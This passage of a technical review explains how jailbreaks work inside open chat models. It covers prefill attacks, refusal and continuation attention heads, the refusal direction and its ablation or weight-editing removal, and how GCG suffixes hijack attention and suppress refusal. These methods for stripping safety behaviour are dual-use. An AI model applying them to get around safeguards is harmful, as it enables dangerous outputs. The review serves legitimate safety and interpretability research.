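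Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a gradient-based explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Training on a token pushes its score up by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, 1 − p is 0.98. It falls to 0.05 for a later word that the model gives a probability of 0.95 because the refusal is already under way. They prove that if the base model is almost certain of every later token, those positions contribute almost nothing to the gradient at the start of training. This holds for both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, a common way to train on comparisons between answers.

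Real models only partly meet that condition. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities in the Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B base models. In both refusals and harmful answers, the probabilities rose sharply after the first positions but levelled off at around 0.5. They argue that this is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings would do. But a probability of 0.5 still leaves a push of 0.5, so the later tokens of a refusal contribute to training. Most of that contribution may teach the model how to phrase a refusal rather than whether to refuse, but their measurement can't show whether it does.

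*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers a rival explanation that doesn't depend on refusals being predictable. It argues that early tokens receive gradient from many terms of the loss because they influence every later prediction, while the signal from late tokens is diluted over a long context. If this were the main cause, fine-tuning for any purpose should change early tokens most. Under Lyu and colleagues' account, this should happen mainly where the rest of an answer follows easily from its opening.

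Shallow alignment isn't inevitable under either account. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess a request and commit to a decision before replying. The changes from that training were spread across the assessment and peaked near the decision, rather than being concentrated in the first few tokens.

### Prefilling

Prefilling means starting the model's answer with chosen words and letting the model continue from there. It requires control over the text in the assistant's turn, which anyone running an open model has. It also directly tests whether alignment is shallow, because it supplies the opening words without a suffix.

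Qi and colleagues collected harmful answers to a set of instructions, then prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses with the first tokens of those answers. Without prefilling, the model gave almost no harmful answers to these instructions.

| Harmful tokens supplied | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% |
| 10 | 51.5% |
| 20 | 56.1% |
| 40 | 57.0% |

Most of the effect comes from the first five tokens, as shallow alignment would predict, but the rate of harmful continuations then levels off well below 100%. Even after 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the model failed to produce a harmful continuation in more than 40% of cases. Some of these may have been poor answers rather than refusals, but the figures are not evidence that safety training affects only the opening.

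Later models show the same weakness. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that several open chat models, including gpt-oss, refused nearly all AdvBench requests when asked directly but fewer than 10% after a 25-token harmful prefill. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, withstood longer prefills, but its refusal rate was below 25% after 100 tokens. These rates are based on refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so an answer that drifts into something vague and harmless counts as a failure to refuse, and the figures aren't comparable with the table above.

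In the same experiments, when the tokens that open the assistant's turn were inserted partway through an answer, Claude Sonnet 4 went back to refusing over 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens. So the model can still refuse late in an answer, but it rarely does unless the text resembles the beginning of a turn.

Lyu and colleagues found that inserting a short harmful passage well into a refusal can also make the rest of the answer harmful. They conclude that the model's tendency to stay consistent with the preceding text matters more than depth in the answer.

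### Attention heads that continue and attention heads that refuse

If an affirmative opening pulls the model towards compliance while safety training pulls it towards refusal, different components might be responsible for each pull. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for these components among the attention heads of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

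Researchers compared two prompts made from the same harmful request and the same short affirmative phrase. When the phrase came at the end of the user's message, the models usually refused. When it came after the marker that closes the user's turn, where the model reads it as the start of its own answer, they gave harmful answers far more often. This second prompt amounts to a short prefill.

To find which attention heads caused the difference, Deng and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching. They copied one head's output at a time between the jailbreak run and the refused run and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. In Llama 2, only a few heads had a large effect, most of them in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27. The paper describes copying activations from the jailbreak run into the refused one, but its formula would then give high scores to heads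 that make no difference, so the copying probably went the other way.

Deng and colleagues set the output of each of the ten highest-scoring heads to zero, one at a time, while the model answered the jailbreak prompts. They called a head a safety head if zeroing it made the attack succeed more often, and a continuation head if it made the attack succeed less often. They then zeroed up to three heads of each kind together, and also multiplied their outputs by up to five. The table gives attack success rates in percent for Llama-2-7B-Chat with three heads altered at a time.

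| Intervention | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 26.0 | 58.0 |
| Safety heads set to zero | 34.0 | 38.0 | 75.0 |
| Continuation heads set to zero | 11.2 | 20.0 | 44.0 |
| Random heads set to zero | 15.6 | 25.0 | 58.0 |
| Safety heads multiplied by 5 | 4.4 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Continuation heads multiplied by 5 | 64.2 | 63.0 | 92.0 |

The "safety" and "continuation" heads are named for the effect of zeroing them, so the second and third rows partly repeat the definition. The random heads, which changed almost nothing, are a better check, as is the finding that amplifying heads has the opposite effect to zeroing them. Scaling the heads in Qwen2.5 produced the same pattern.

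The table gives less support to the idea that these few heads determine the outcome. With three continuation heads removed, Llama 2 still gave about 70% to 77% as many harmful answers as before, so most of the tendency to continue must come from other parts of the model. Multiplying a head's output by five has a much larger effect, but it puts the model in a state that normal text may never produce. The answers were also only 32 tokens long, too short to show whether a model that began to comply would have refused later.

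The safety heads also seem to do different jobs in the two models. Deng and colleagues asked each model whether a request was harmful and allowed only "Yes" or "No" as an answer, so that the model could recognise harm without refusing. Removing the safety heads cut the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 recognised from 89.0% to 51.5%. In Qwen2.5, removing them made no difference (97.1% both times), but multiplying their output by five cut the share to 44.6%. The researchers conclude that Llama 2's safety heads help it recognise harm, while Qwen2.5's mainly drive refusal and, at five times their normal output, do so strongly enough to interfere with answering "Yes". The Llama 2 result is fairly direct evidence for this, but the drop in Qwen2.5 could also mean that such a large change simply disrupted the model.

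Deng and colleagues explain how an opening already in place can compete with a refusal, in two models with about 7 billion parameters each. They list adversarial suffixes among the attacks they have yet to test, so their results don't show that a GCG suffix acts on the same heads.

### What the opening leaves unexplained

On Gemma 2, many GCG suffixes do more than make the model say "Sure". Ben-Tov and colleagues prefilled the model's answers with the same kind of affirmative sentence that the suffixes had been optimised to produce. Many of the suffixes still made these attacks succeed more often than a filler string of exclamation marks did.

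Conversely, some GCG suffixes got the model to open with "Sure" and offer to help, but it refused in the next sentence. An affirmative opening therefore doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. This fits the prefilling results, in which Llama-2-7B-Chat often refused even when the prefilled text had begun a harmful answer.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) links stronger suppression of unsafe text late in an answer to better resistance to prefilling. But when Qi and colleagues deepened Llama 2's alignment, prefilling almost stopped working, while GCG kept part of its success. This also suggests that GCG does not depend on the answer's opening alone, because otherwise the two attacks should have weakened together.

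Shallow alignment explains why GCG can succeed by targeting only a few opening words, but it doesn't explain everything the suffix does. The easiest way to make "Sure" likely may be to weaken whatever in the model produces refusals. If so, the search would select suffixes that do this, even though its loss measures only the probability of the target words. The weakening would last beyond those words because later answer tokens can still attend to the suffix and to the template tokens whose representations it has altered.

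## The refusal direction and how one suffix suppresses it

To test whether a suffix weakens a model's tendency to refuse, researchers need something inside the model to measure. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a candidate, a single vector in the residual stream. They extracted one such vector from each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and tested whether it controls refusal. They then examined how an adversarial suffix affects it in the smallest model.

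### Extracting the direction

The method, difference-in-means, compares two groups of prompts. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful requests, drawn from AdvBench and two similar collections, and on 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. At a given layer and template token, they averaged the residual-stream vectors within each group and subtracted one average from the other:

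r = (mean of x over harmful requests) − (mean of x over harmless requests)

Suppose again that each vector has only two numbers. If the harmful mean is (4, 1) and the harmless mean is (0, 1), then r is (4, 0). Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂ = (1, 0). With these vectors, the two interventions introduced earlier change an activation x as follows:

Activation addition: x′ = x + r

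Directional ablation: x′ = x − r̂(r̂·x)

Addition moves the harmless mean from (0, 1) to (4, 1), which is the harmful mean. Ablation moves a harmful request from (3, 2) to (0, 2), removing its component along r and leaving the other component unchanged.

Subtracting r would also move a harmful request away from the harmful group, but it would shift harmless requests too. In the example, subtraction takes (3, 2) to (−1, 2), close to the harmless requests, but it also takes the harmless mean to (−4, 1), where no normal prompt would be. Ablation leaves that mean in place. Subtraction had the same side effect in Llama-3 8B. It prevented refusals about as well as ablation, but it more than doubled the model's loss on its own normal answers to harmless instructions, from 0.195 to 0.441. With ablation, the loss was 0.213.

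Every combination of layer and template token gives its own candidate for r. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five template tokens, so it has 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on 32 more requests of each kind and chose the one whose ablation made refusal openings such as "I cannot" least likely. The winner also had to meet three conditions:

- Adding it had to make the model likely to refuse harmless requests.
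- Ablating it had to leave the model's first-token predictions on harmless requests almost unchanged.
- It had to come from the first 80% of the layers.

The last condition rules out a trivial solution. Near the end of the network, a direction may represent little more than the word "I", and removing it would stop the model from writing its usual refusal without affecting whatever led it to refuse. The chosen layer ranged from about a quarter of the way through Llama-2 70B to more than three-quarters of the way through Qwen 72B.

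### Removing it and adding it

For the main test, Arditi and colleagues ablated the chosen direction at every token and layer, after each attention step and each MLP step, so that later layers couldn't restore it. They tested the models on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, which they hadn't used to extract or select the direction. All 13 models refused nearly all of these requests before ablation and far fewer after it. In Llama-3 8B, the share of answers containing a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that Llama Guard 2 rated safe fell from 97% to 15%.

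The gap between 1% and 15% comes from answers that are neither refusals nor harmful. For example, when Gemma 7B was asked for a bomb tutorial with the refusal direction removed, it gave instructions for mixing baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, which is roughly a recipe for a bath bomb.

Adding the refusal direction r made the models refuse harmless requests too. Arditi and colleagues added it at every token, but only at the layer it came from, while the models responded to 100 harmless Alpaca instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

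The direction passed tests of both necessity and sufficiency. With the direction ablated, Llama-3 8B could still repeat a sentence beginning "I cannot provide instructions" when asked, so ablation was not just blocking certain words.

Editing the weights so that no component writes along r makes the ablation permanent. Arditi and colleagues tested models edited this way to see whether other abilities had suffered. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, for the largest model of each family. MMLU tests general knowledge, ARC tests school science, GSM8K has arithmetic word problems, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions.

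| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Most of the changes on the first three tests are within the noise. The clearest exception among the 13 models was Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points on GSM8K. On TruthfulQA, however, every model got worse, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, so a good answer often has to reject the premise. One question asks why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama-3 8B corrected the premise, while the edited model suggested reasons for a cover-up. Perhaps the direction also helps models reject false premises, a milder form of resistance than refusal, though one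 example and a small drop in scores are weak evidence.

Ablation worked much less well on Llama 2 when the model ran with its default system prompt, which tells it to be safe and lawful. With the prompt, the three sizes of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 4.4% to 22.6% of HarmBench requests, compared with 61.0% to 79.9% without it. The prompt's wording can't be the whole reason, because the same text made little difference to two Qwen models. "A single direction" is therefore a simplification for Llama 2, where apparently either something besides this vector can sustain refusals or the relevant direction changes when a system prompt is present.

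These were models from 2023 and 2024, and other researchers have since tested the direction on newer ones. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that adding the difference-in-means vector produced refusals in every model it tested, but also argues that several directions can control refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compared refused prompts with answered ones, instead of harmful prompts with harmless ones, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and checked the resulting direction by adding and removing it.

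*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) ablated such directions in five models, including Gemma3-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B. For each model, it looked for the weakest ablation that got past at least 30% of refusals on ten harmful prompts. Meeting that threshold shows that the direction affects refusal, but not that it accounts for most of it. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared older and newer releases of open models and reports that resistance to this kind of ablation has grown in some model families but not in others.

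### What the direction represents

The name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does. Arditi and colleagues say its meaning is unclear and could be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. In that case, the model would represent a request as harmful, and later layers would turn this into a refusal.

A side experiment by Arditi and colleagues makes this reading more plausible. They took the direction from four chat models and compared it with activations in the corresponding base models, which hadn't been trained to refuse anything. Activations for harmful prompts already lay much closer to the direction than activations for harmless ones. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses an existing representation for refusal. If so, the direction must originally have represented something else.

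The refusal direction may reflect more than harm, because AdvBench requests and Alpaca instructions also differ in subject and style. Young cites work by Petrov in which comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topics yielded no functional refusal direction. Topic may have contributed to the original effect, or the difference between closely matched prompts may be too small to estimate well.

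Repeated extractions give nearly the same refusal direction. *AnchorRep* extracted one from Llama-3-8B by a somewhat different procedure, then repeated the extraction with different random seeds, prompt wordings and numbers of prompts. Every version had a cosine similarity of at least 0.94 with the original (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found an average similarity of 0.96 across 100 random samples of prompts, but it also found that refusals of harmless requests lay along a quite different direction. The stability across repeated extractions rules out an accident of sampling, but it doesn't settle what the vector means, because a consistent difference in topic would produce an equally stable vector.

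### One suffix in Qwen 1.8B

Arditi and colleagues then used the direction to study an adversarial suffix in Qwen 1.8B Chat, a small model with 24 layers. They used their own version of GCG to make 100 suffixes of 20 tokens, each optimised for a single AdvBench request, and kept the one that worked on a wide range of other requests.

Next they ran each of 128 harmful requests that the model normally refuses three times: on its own, with the adversarial suffix, and with a fresh random suffix of the same length. The random suffix served as a control, because 20 tokens of nonsense might change the activations even if they had no effect on refusal. For comparison, they ran 128 harmless instructions.

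At each layer, they measured how closely the activation at the last token pointed along the refusal direction:

cos(x, r) = (x·r) / (|x| |r|)

In the two-number example, the harmful request at (3, 2) has a cosine of 0.83 and the harmless mean at (0, 1) has a cosine of 0.

In Qwen, harmful requests had a high cosine with the refusal direction at the position from which the model predicts its first word. The cosine stayed high with a random suffix, but with the adversarial suffix it fell steeply, to about the level of harmless instructions.

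The cosine can fall even when the part along r stays the same, because it depends on the whole vector. For example, if a suffix moved the activation from (3, 2) to (3, 9), where the first coordinate is the part along r, the cosine would drop from 0.83 to 0.32. The random suffix partly controls for this, and the next measurement does so more directly because it includes only the part along r.

### Which heads write less

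The residual stream at a token is a sum, so its component along r̂ is a sum too:

r̂·x = r̂·(token embedding) + Σ r̂·(output of each attention head) + Σ r̂·(output of each MLP)

Direct feature attribution means reading off these terms one by one. In an invented example, the embedding is (0.5, 1.5), one head adds (1.5, 0.3), another adds (0.9, −1) and an MLP adds (0.1, 1.2). The total is (3, 2). The two heads contribute 1.5 and 0.9 of the 3 along r, which is most of it. The method measures only what each component writes directly, so an earlier head that only supplied information to those two heads would score zero.

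Arditi and colleagues ranked the components of Qwen 1.8B this way on plain harmful requests and picked the eight attention heads that wrote most to the refusal direction. The adversarial suffix sharply reduced these heads' contributions, but random suffixes did not reduce them in the same way. The comparison with random suffixes is needed because heads chosen for high scores in one condition would tend to score somewhat lower in any other.

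The last step was to check which tokens the eight heads attended to. From the last token, they normally attended mostly to the request, which contains the harmful content. The adversarial suffix shifted much of their attention from the request to the suffix, far more than a random suffix did.

Together, the measurements suggest that certain attention heads read the harmful words in the request and write a signal along the refusal direction at the last token, which later layers turn into a refusal. The suffix appears to draw these heads' attention to itself, so they write less of the signal and the model answers as it would answer a harmless request. This mechanism doesn't require the suffix to contain an argument, which would explain why it can be gibberish.

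### How much the suffix study establishes

The ablation experiments support the last step in this sequence well. Removing the direction was enough to make the models, including Qwen 1.8B, comply, so a suffix that removes most of it could plausibly have the same effect.

The evidence for the earlier steps is only correlational. Arditi and colleagues didn't test whether refusals return when the eight heads are forced to attend to the request again, or when the missing part of the direction is added back with the suffix in place. They cite a 2023 study in which amplifying a direction for harmfulness increased refusals even under jailbreaks. In that study, however, adversarial suffixes barely changed the harmfulness direction, which they note contrasts with their own result. The heads may also have written less partly because the suffix changed something other than their attention.

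The analysis also covers only one model and one suffix. Arditi and colleagues list this among the paper's limitations and call the analysis preliminary. They would have preferred to analyse more of both, but they had trouble finding suffixes that worked across requests and models. They chose this suffix from 100 because it worked so widely, which makes it unusual. The other 99 might have worked by a different mechanism, even on the requests for which GCG had optimised them.

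Some later papers leave these limits out. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026), a study of a defence that monitors a model's activations, cites the result as showing that GCG suffixes in general succeed by suppressing this direction. Its own experiments on Llama-3-8B don't show whether ordinary GCG suffixes do this, because the objective of its attack explicitly includes suppressing the refusal direction.

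The first half of the finding, that successful suffixes suppress the refusal direction, now has much broader support. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen-2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each model, they ran GCG with 100 random seeds on each of the 100 JailbreakBench requests, producing 10,000 suffixes. The three most successful suffixes strongly reduced the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the refusal direction, while the three least successful hardly changed it.

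The statistical analysis of all the suffixes is more convincing, because comparing extremes can exaggerate a relationship. Ball and colleagues measured how far each suffix pushed each request back along the refusal direction, as a drop in the dot product with that direction. In all four models, the larger the push, the more likely the suffix was to work on a request that GCG hadn't optimised it for. This evidence is mostly correlational, although a search that also rewarded the push produced somewhat more successful suffixes at some settings. The models are also small or old, and none is commercial.

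The size of the effect may depend on the model. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features. GCG didn't work on the paper's Gemma and Llama models, so the paper tested ready-made suffixes. These suppressed safety-related features more strongly in Gemma than in Llama.

The second half of the finding, about the eight heads, has less evidence behind it. Ball and colleagues measured the resulting activations but not which heads changed them. In a much larger study centred on Gemma 2, Ben-Tov and colleagues found that GCG suffixes dominate the information that attention brings to the template tokens, but they left the connection to earlier work on directions for future research. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) ran a causal test on another kind of jailbreak that also draws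 attention away from the harmful request. Switching off the heads whose attention to the request fell most weakened the refusal signal more than switching off random heads. This makes the proposed sequence more believable, but for GCG suffixes, the evidence that diverted attention weakens the refusal direction still comes mainly from Qwen 1.8B.

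## How suffixes draw attention away from the request

In Qwen 1.8B, one adversarial suffix drew eight attention heads away from the harmful request. A year later, Ben-Tov and colleagues studied attention across 1,200 suffixes, mainly in Gemma2-2B, a small chat model from Google. They used GCG to optimise each suffix for a single request, then tested the suffixes on 741 harmful requests. Some suffixes were much more universal than others, meaning they worked on many more of the requests. They looked for what the universal suffixes did differently, and checked their findings on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B.

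### Where a suffix can act

Tokens can't attend to later ones, so a suffix can't change the vectors the model computes for the words of the request before it. Its effect must occur later, at the template tokens or in the answer.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the first of these routes with attention knockout. When they blocked the template tokens from attending to the suffix in 1,000 successful attacks, nearly all of the attacks failed.

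On its own, this result is weaker evidence than it may seem. The model predicts the first word of its answer at the last template token, so blocking that path in every layer prevents the suffix's content from affecting the first word. The model therefore begins roughly as it would without a suffix, usually with a refusal. Later answer tokens can still attend to the suffix, but by then they are continuing a refusal.

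In a second version of the test, Ben-Tov and colleagues avoided this problem by prefilling an affirmative opening, so the model no longer needed the suffix to produce one. Blocking the same path still made most of the attacks fail, even though the answer tokens could attend to the suffix directly. The suffix must therefore do more than make the model say "Sure". The template tokens must carry information from it that affects the answer well after its opening words.

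Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested the reverse with activation patching on 300 pairs of attacks. In each pair, they copied only the attention outputs at the template tokens from a successful attack into a failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

Again, part of this result is expected, because copying the attention outputs recreates much of the successful run at the template tokens, and the first answer token depends on the last of them. It was less predictable that the attacks would keep working after the first token, since later answer tokens could still attend to the original prompt. The test shows that the template tokens can carry a successful attack, but it doesn't show that everything they carry came from the suffix, because the copied vectors also include information that attention brought from the request.

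### Measuring the suffix's share

To separate the suffix's contribution from the rest, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score. At a template token in a given layer, the attention output y is a sum over all the tokens that the heads attend to. It can be split by source:

y = c_request + c_suffix + c_rest

Here c_suffix, for example, is the total that the heads copy from the suffix tokens. The dominance score of a group T measures how much of the output lies in its contribution:

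D(T) = (c_T · y) / (y · y)

As a two-dimensional example, suppose the request contributes (1, 0), the suffix (3, 1) and everything else (0, 1). The total is (4, 2), and its dot product with itself is 20. The dot products of the three contributions with the total are 4, 14 and 2. Dividing these by 20 gives scores of 0.2 for the request, 0.7 for the suffix and 0.1 for the rest.

The scores always add up to 1, though a group's score is negative if its contribution points against the total. The scores can differ a lot from the attention weights. A head may put most of its weight on one token and still copy very little from it, because the learned matrix turns that token's vector into a short one. The dominance score accounts for this, while a plot of attention weights would show only the large weight.

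Any text placed just before the template tokens contributes something to them, so a high score means little without a comparison. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared six kinds of suffix and found that GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as the others, while the request's contribution faded. They call this hijacking because the suffix takes over how the template tokens gather information from the prompt.

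### Stronger hijackers are more universal

Ben-Tov and colleagues then tested whether suffixes that dominated more strongly also worked on more requests. The Spearman correlation was 0.55 at layer 20 of 26 in Gemma2-2B and 0.62 at layer 21 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Spearman's coefficient compares two rankings. It is 1 if they agree exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. As an illustration, take five suffixes in order of dominance, strongest first, and suppose that their ranks for universality are 3, 1, 2, 5 and 4. The differences in rank are 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the squares add up to 8, and the coefficient is

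1 − (6 × 8) / (5 × 24) = 0.6

At about this level of correlation, the suffix with the strongest hijacking effect can rank only third in universality, though the same three suffixes still rank highest on both measures.

More universal suffixes tend to dominate the template tokens more, even among failed attacks. If successful attacks always had high dominance scores for some other reason, a suffix that succeeds more often would automatically have a higher average score, but that would not explain the correlation among failed attacks.

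A correlation of 0.55 means that dominance accounts for about 30% of the variation in the ranking by universality. Some suffixes must dominate strongly and still work on few requests, and the dominance score doesn't explain why. The correlation also doesn't establish that hijacking makes a suffix universal. Ben-Tov and colleagues have some evidence for this from interventions. Rewarding hijacking during the search could produce more universal suffixes, and suppressing it in the model works as a partial defence. Both results make a causal link more likely, although either change may also have affected something besides dominance.

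The score also leaves out the MLP layers. An MLP can't move information from the suffix to a template token, but it can amplify or transform what attention has already moved there, so two suffixes with the same dominance score could have quite different effects after a few MLP layers.

In role-play jailbreaks, where the attack is ordinary prose, MLPs seem to matter about as much as attention heads. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) used 32 pairs of prompts and replaced the outputs of selected components with those from another version of the prompt. Replacing only MLP outputs reduced harmful compliance by 40.6 percentage points, replacing only attention heads reduced it by 34.4 points, and replacing both reduced it by 53.1 points. The effects overlap, since the separate reductions add up to 75 points. The sample is small, and no comparable test exists yet for the 1,200 GCG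 suffixes, but MLPs probably play some part there too.

### The same shift in other models

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, found a similar loss of attention to the request in four open chat models: Gemma2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They ran GCG with 60-token suffixes for 2,000 steps on 100 AdvBench requests.

Their measure was simpler than the dominance score. For each attention head, they added up the attention weights from the last input token to the request, then divided the total by the same sum for the request alone. If a head's weights on the request add up to 0.5 without a suffix and 0.15 with one, its attention rate is 0.3.

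In Gemma2-9B, the median rate across all heads and layers fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end. The suffix had 60 tokens at both points, so adding a string of that length alone reduced attention to the request by about a fifth in the typical head, and optimisation accounted for the rest of the drop. Attention to the request also fell significantly in the other three models.

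GCG's loss contains no term for attention, so the search must have selected these suffixes only because they made the target answer more likely. That fits the hijacking account, but the search changes everything about a suffix at once, including what it writes into the residual stream. The drop in attention to the request could therefore be a side effect of some other change that causes the jailbreak.

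Hu and colleagues then took jailbreaks and replaced a random share of the added tokens with the letter "x". They tested GCG, AutoDAN, which searches for attacks in readable prose, and many-shot jailbreaking, which puts a long series of example exchanges before the request. When they replaced fewer tokens, the attacks succeeded more often and the request received less attention. This extends the pattern beyond meaningless suffixes but has the same weakness, because replacing tokens disrupts a jailbreak's wording as well as its effect on attention. The median also counts every head equally, including the many that probably have nothing to do with refusal. Like Ben-Tov and colleagues, Hu and colleagues studied only models with at most 9 billion parameters.

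### When the adversarial string comes first

Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, report successful attacks that leave attention on the request, so diverted attention can't explain them. They ran GCG on five open models, once with the adversarial string after the request, as is usual, and once with it before. They used 100 requests from AdvBench, with GPT-4 as the judge.

Neither position was consistently better. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, 35% of attacks succeeded with the string in front and 40% with the string behind, while on Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 60% and 45%.

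The later layers of Llama 2 attended more to the adversarial string when it came after the request, as Ben-Tov and colleagues would predict. When the string came first, most layers attended mainly to the request, even though the attack had succeeded, and only the earlier layers attended more to the string. The other models showed the same trend. Eddoubi and colleagues conclude that attention does not fully explain why these attacks work, and suggest combining it with measures such as the refusal direction.

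Token order is a likely explanation, though they didn't test it. When the string comes before the request, the request's tokens can attend to it, so the string can change their vectors directly. The template tokens may then attend to the request as usual, but the changed vectors may no longer lead the later layers to process it as harmful. A suffix can't do this because the request's tokens can't attend to tokens that come after them. On this reading, GCG finds hijacking when the string must go at the end, while a string at the front can produce the same result by changing the request's vectors.

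Their measurements also differ from those of Ben-Tov and colleagues, so it is hard to establish that the results directly contradict each other. Eddoubi and colleagues recorded attention from the tokens of the target answer, not from the template tokens, and they averaged attention weights without considering what the heads copied. A few tokens in the string could therefore have a large effect that the average hides.

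GCG can also be used against Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model that has no attention heads and instead carries information forward in a running state, which it updates at each token. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) optimised a separate suffix for each request and reports a 22% attack success rate on 100 requests, before adding a defence. Some of those requests may have succeeded without any suffix, so the figure is an upper limit on what the suffixes achieved. If the suffixes did contribute, GCG doesn't need attention in the strict sense to work. A state-space model may still have a similar weakness, because its updates also determine how much of each token enters the state, and a later string could displace an earlier request.

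### What the suffix writes

The dominance score measures how much of the attention output comes from the suffix, but not how that contribution affects refusal. A suffix could weaken the refusal signal merely by drawing attention away from the request. It could also add a signal that counteracts refusal.

In an invented example, an attention head gives 0.9 of its attention to the request and copies a signal of 2 along the refusal direction from it, so the head writes 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Adding a suffix takes 0.6 of the attention and leaves the request with 0.3. If the suffix tokens contribute nothing along the refusal direction, the head writes 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, a third of the original signal. If they contribute −1, the head writes 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 0, even though the request still gets 0.3 of the attention.

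*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, which examined several models and suffix attacks, provides evidence for the second possibility. An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention from later tokens than its content seems to justify. Common examples are punctuation marks and the beginning-of-text marker. The paper finds that tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become sinks, and that these sinks make changes along the refusal direction that accumulate across layers and suppress the refusal signal.

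The paper also intervened on the sinks, which partly fills the gap that Arditi and colleagues left between diverted attention and a weakened refusal direction. Strengthening the sinks' influence raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it cut success by up to 84%. These changes are relative, so at most, an attack that worked on 10% of requests would rise to about 38% or fall to about 2%. The interventions show that the sinks affect attack success in the tested models, but the maximum figures don't show how large the effect usually is.

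*From Stories to Features* (2026) tried to describe more fully what changes, using a set of vectors that each stand for a named concept. It compared the last template token before and after adding a suffix made with Faster-GCG, a later version of the search. Across models, the suffixes moved this token towards concepts such as "harmful-content generation" and "secret disclosure". In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards a concept for fulfilling requests written in cipher.

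The cipher result suggests that suffixes work through mismatched generalisation, as Base64 does, and a suffix does look a little like a coded message. But a comparison with the bare request can't separate the effect of a working suffix from the effect of gibberish in general. A random string might also look like cipher to the model, and the model might still refuse. The shift towards harmful content is harder to explain as an effect of gibberish, though it may only reflect that the model is about to write harmful content. The shift is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a successful suffix makes a request look harmless.

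Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, studied individual attention heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They traced the refusal direction back through the heads' learned matrices to estimate how much each early head contributes to it. They compared plain harmful requests with successful jailbreaks of the same requests, including both GCG suffixes and attacks in ordinary prose. Few jailbreaks succeeded, so about 10,000 attempts yielded only 378 usable pairs for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3.

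Some heads, concentrated in the early layers, contributed strongly to the refusal direction on plain requests but much less under attack. The drop came from the tokens added by the attacks, which contributed negatively. So in these heads too, the attack does more than take up attention. When Yin and colleagues suppressed eight of these heads on requests that the model normally refuses, the rate of jailbreak-like answers rose from 0% to over 95%. Suppressing these heads is therefore enough to prevent refusal, though Yin and colleagues note that real attacks may also work in other ways.

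The early heads that Yin and colleagues found don't match the late layers where Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the link with universality, but there was little overlap in what the two studies could have found. Yin and colleagues traced the direction back from layer 12 in Llama 3 and layer 14 in Llama 2, so their search excluded any heads in later layers. They also pooled several kinds of jailbreak, so their result may not apply equally well to GCG suffixes.

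Another group of heads, mostly in the middle layers, responded to harmful requests, and even more strongly when a jailbreak succeeded. The attacks had therefore stopped the refusal without removing every internal sign that the request was harmful.

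## Whether a jailbroken model still recognises harm

A jailbreak might hide the harm, so that the model processes the request like an ordinary one, or it might leave the request marked as harmful in the activations and block only the refusal that would normally follow. There is evidence for both so far. The suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied lowered Qwen 1.8B's activations to the level of harmless instructions, which fits the first possibility. Yin and colleagues found attention heads that responded to harmful requests even more strongly when an attack succeeded, which fits the second.

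In these experiments, a model "recognises" harm if its activations still differ between harmful and harmless requests in a way that researchers have tied to harm. A suffix can't change the activations on the request before it, so any sign of harm there survives. It is still unclear whether that sign reaches the later tokens, where the model begins its answer.

### A harmfulness signal that survives a suffix
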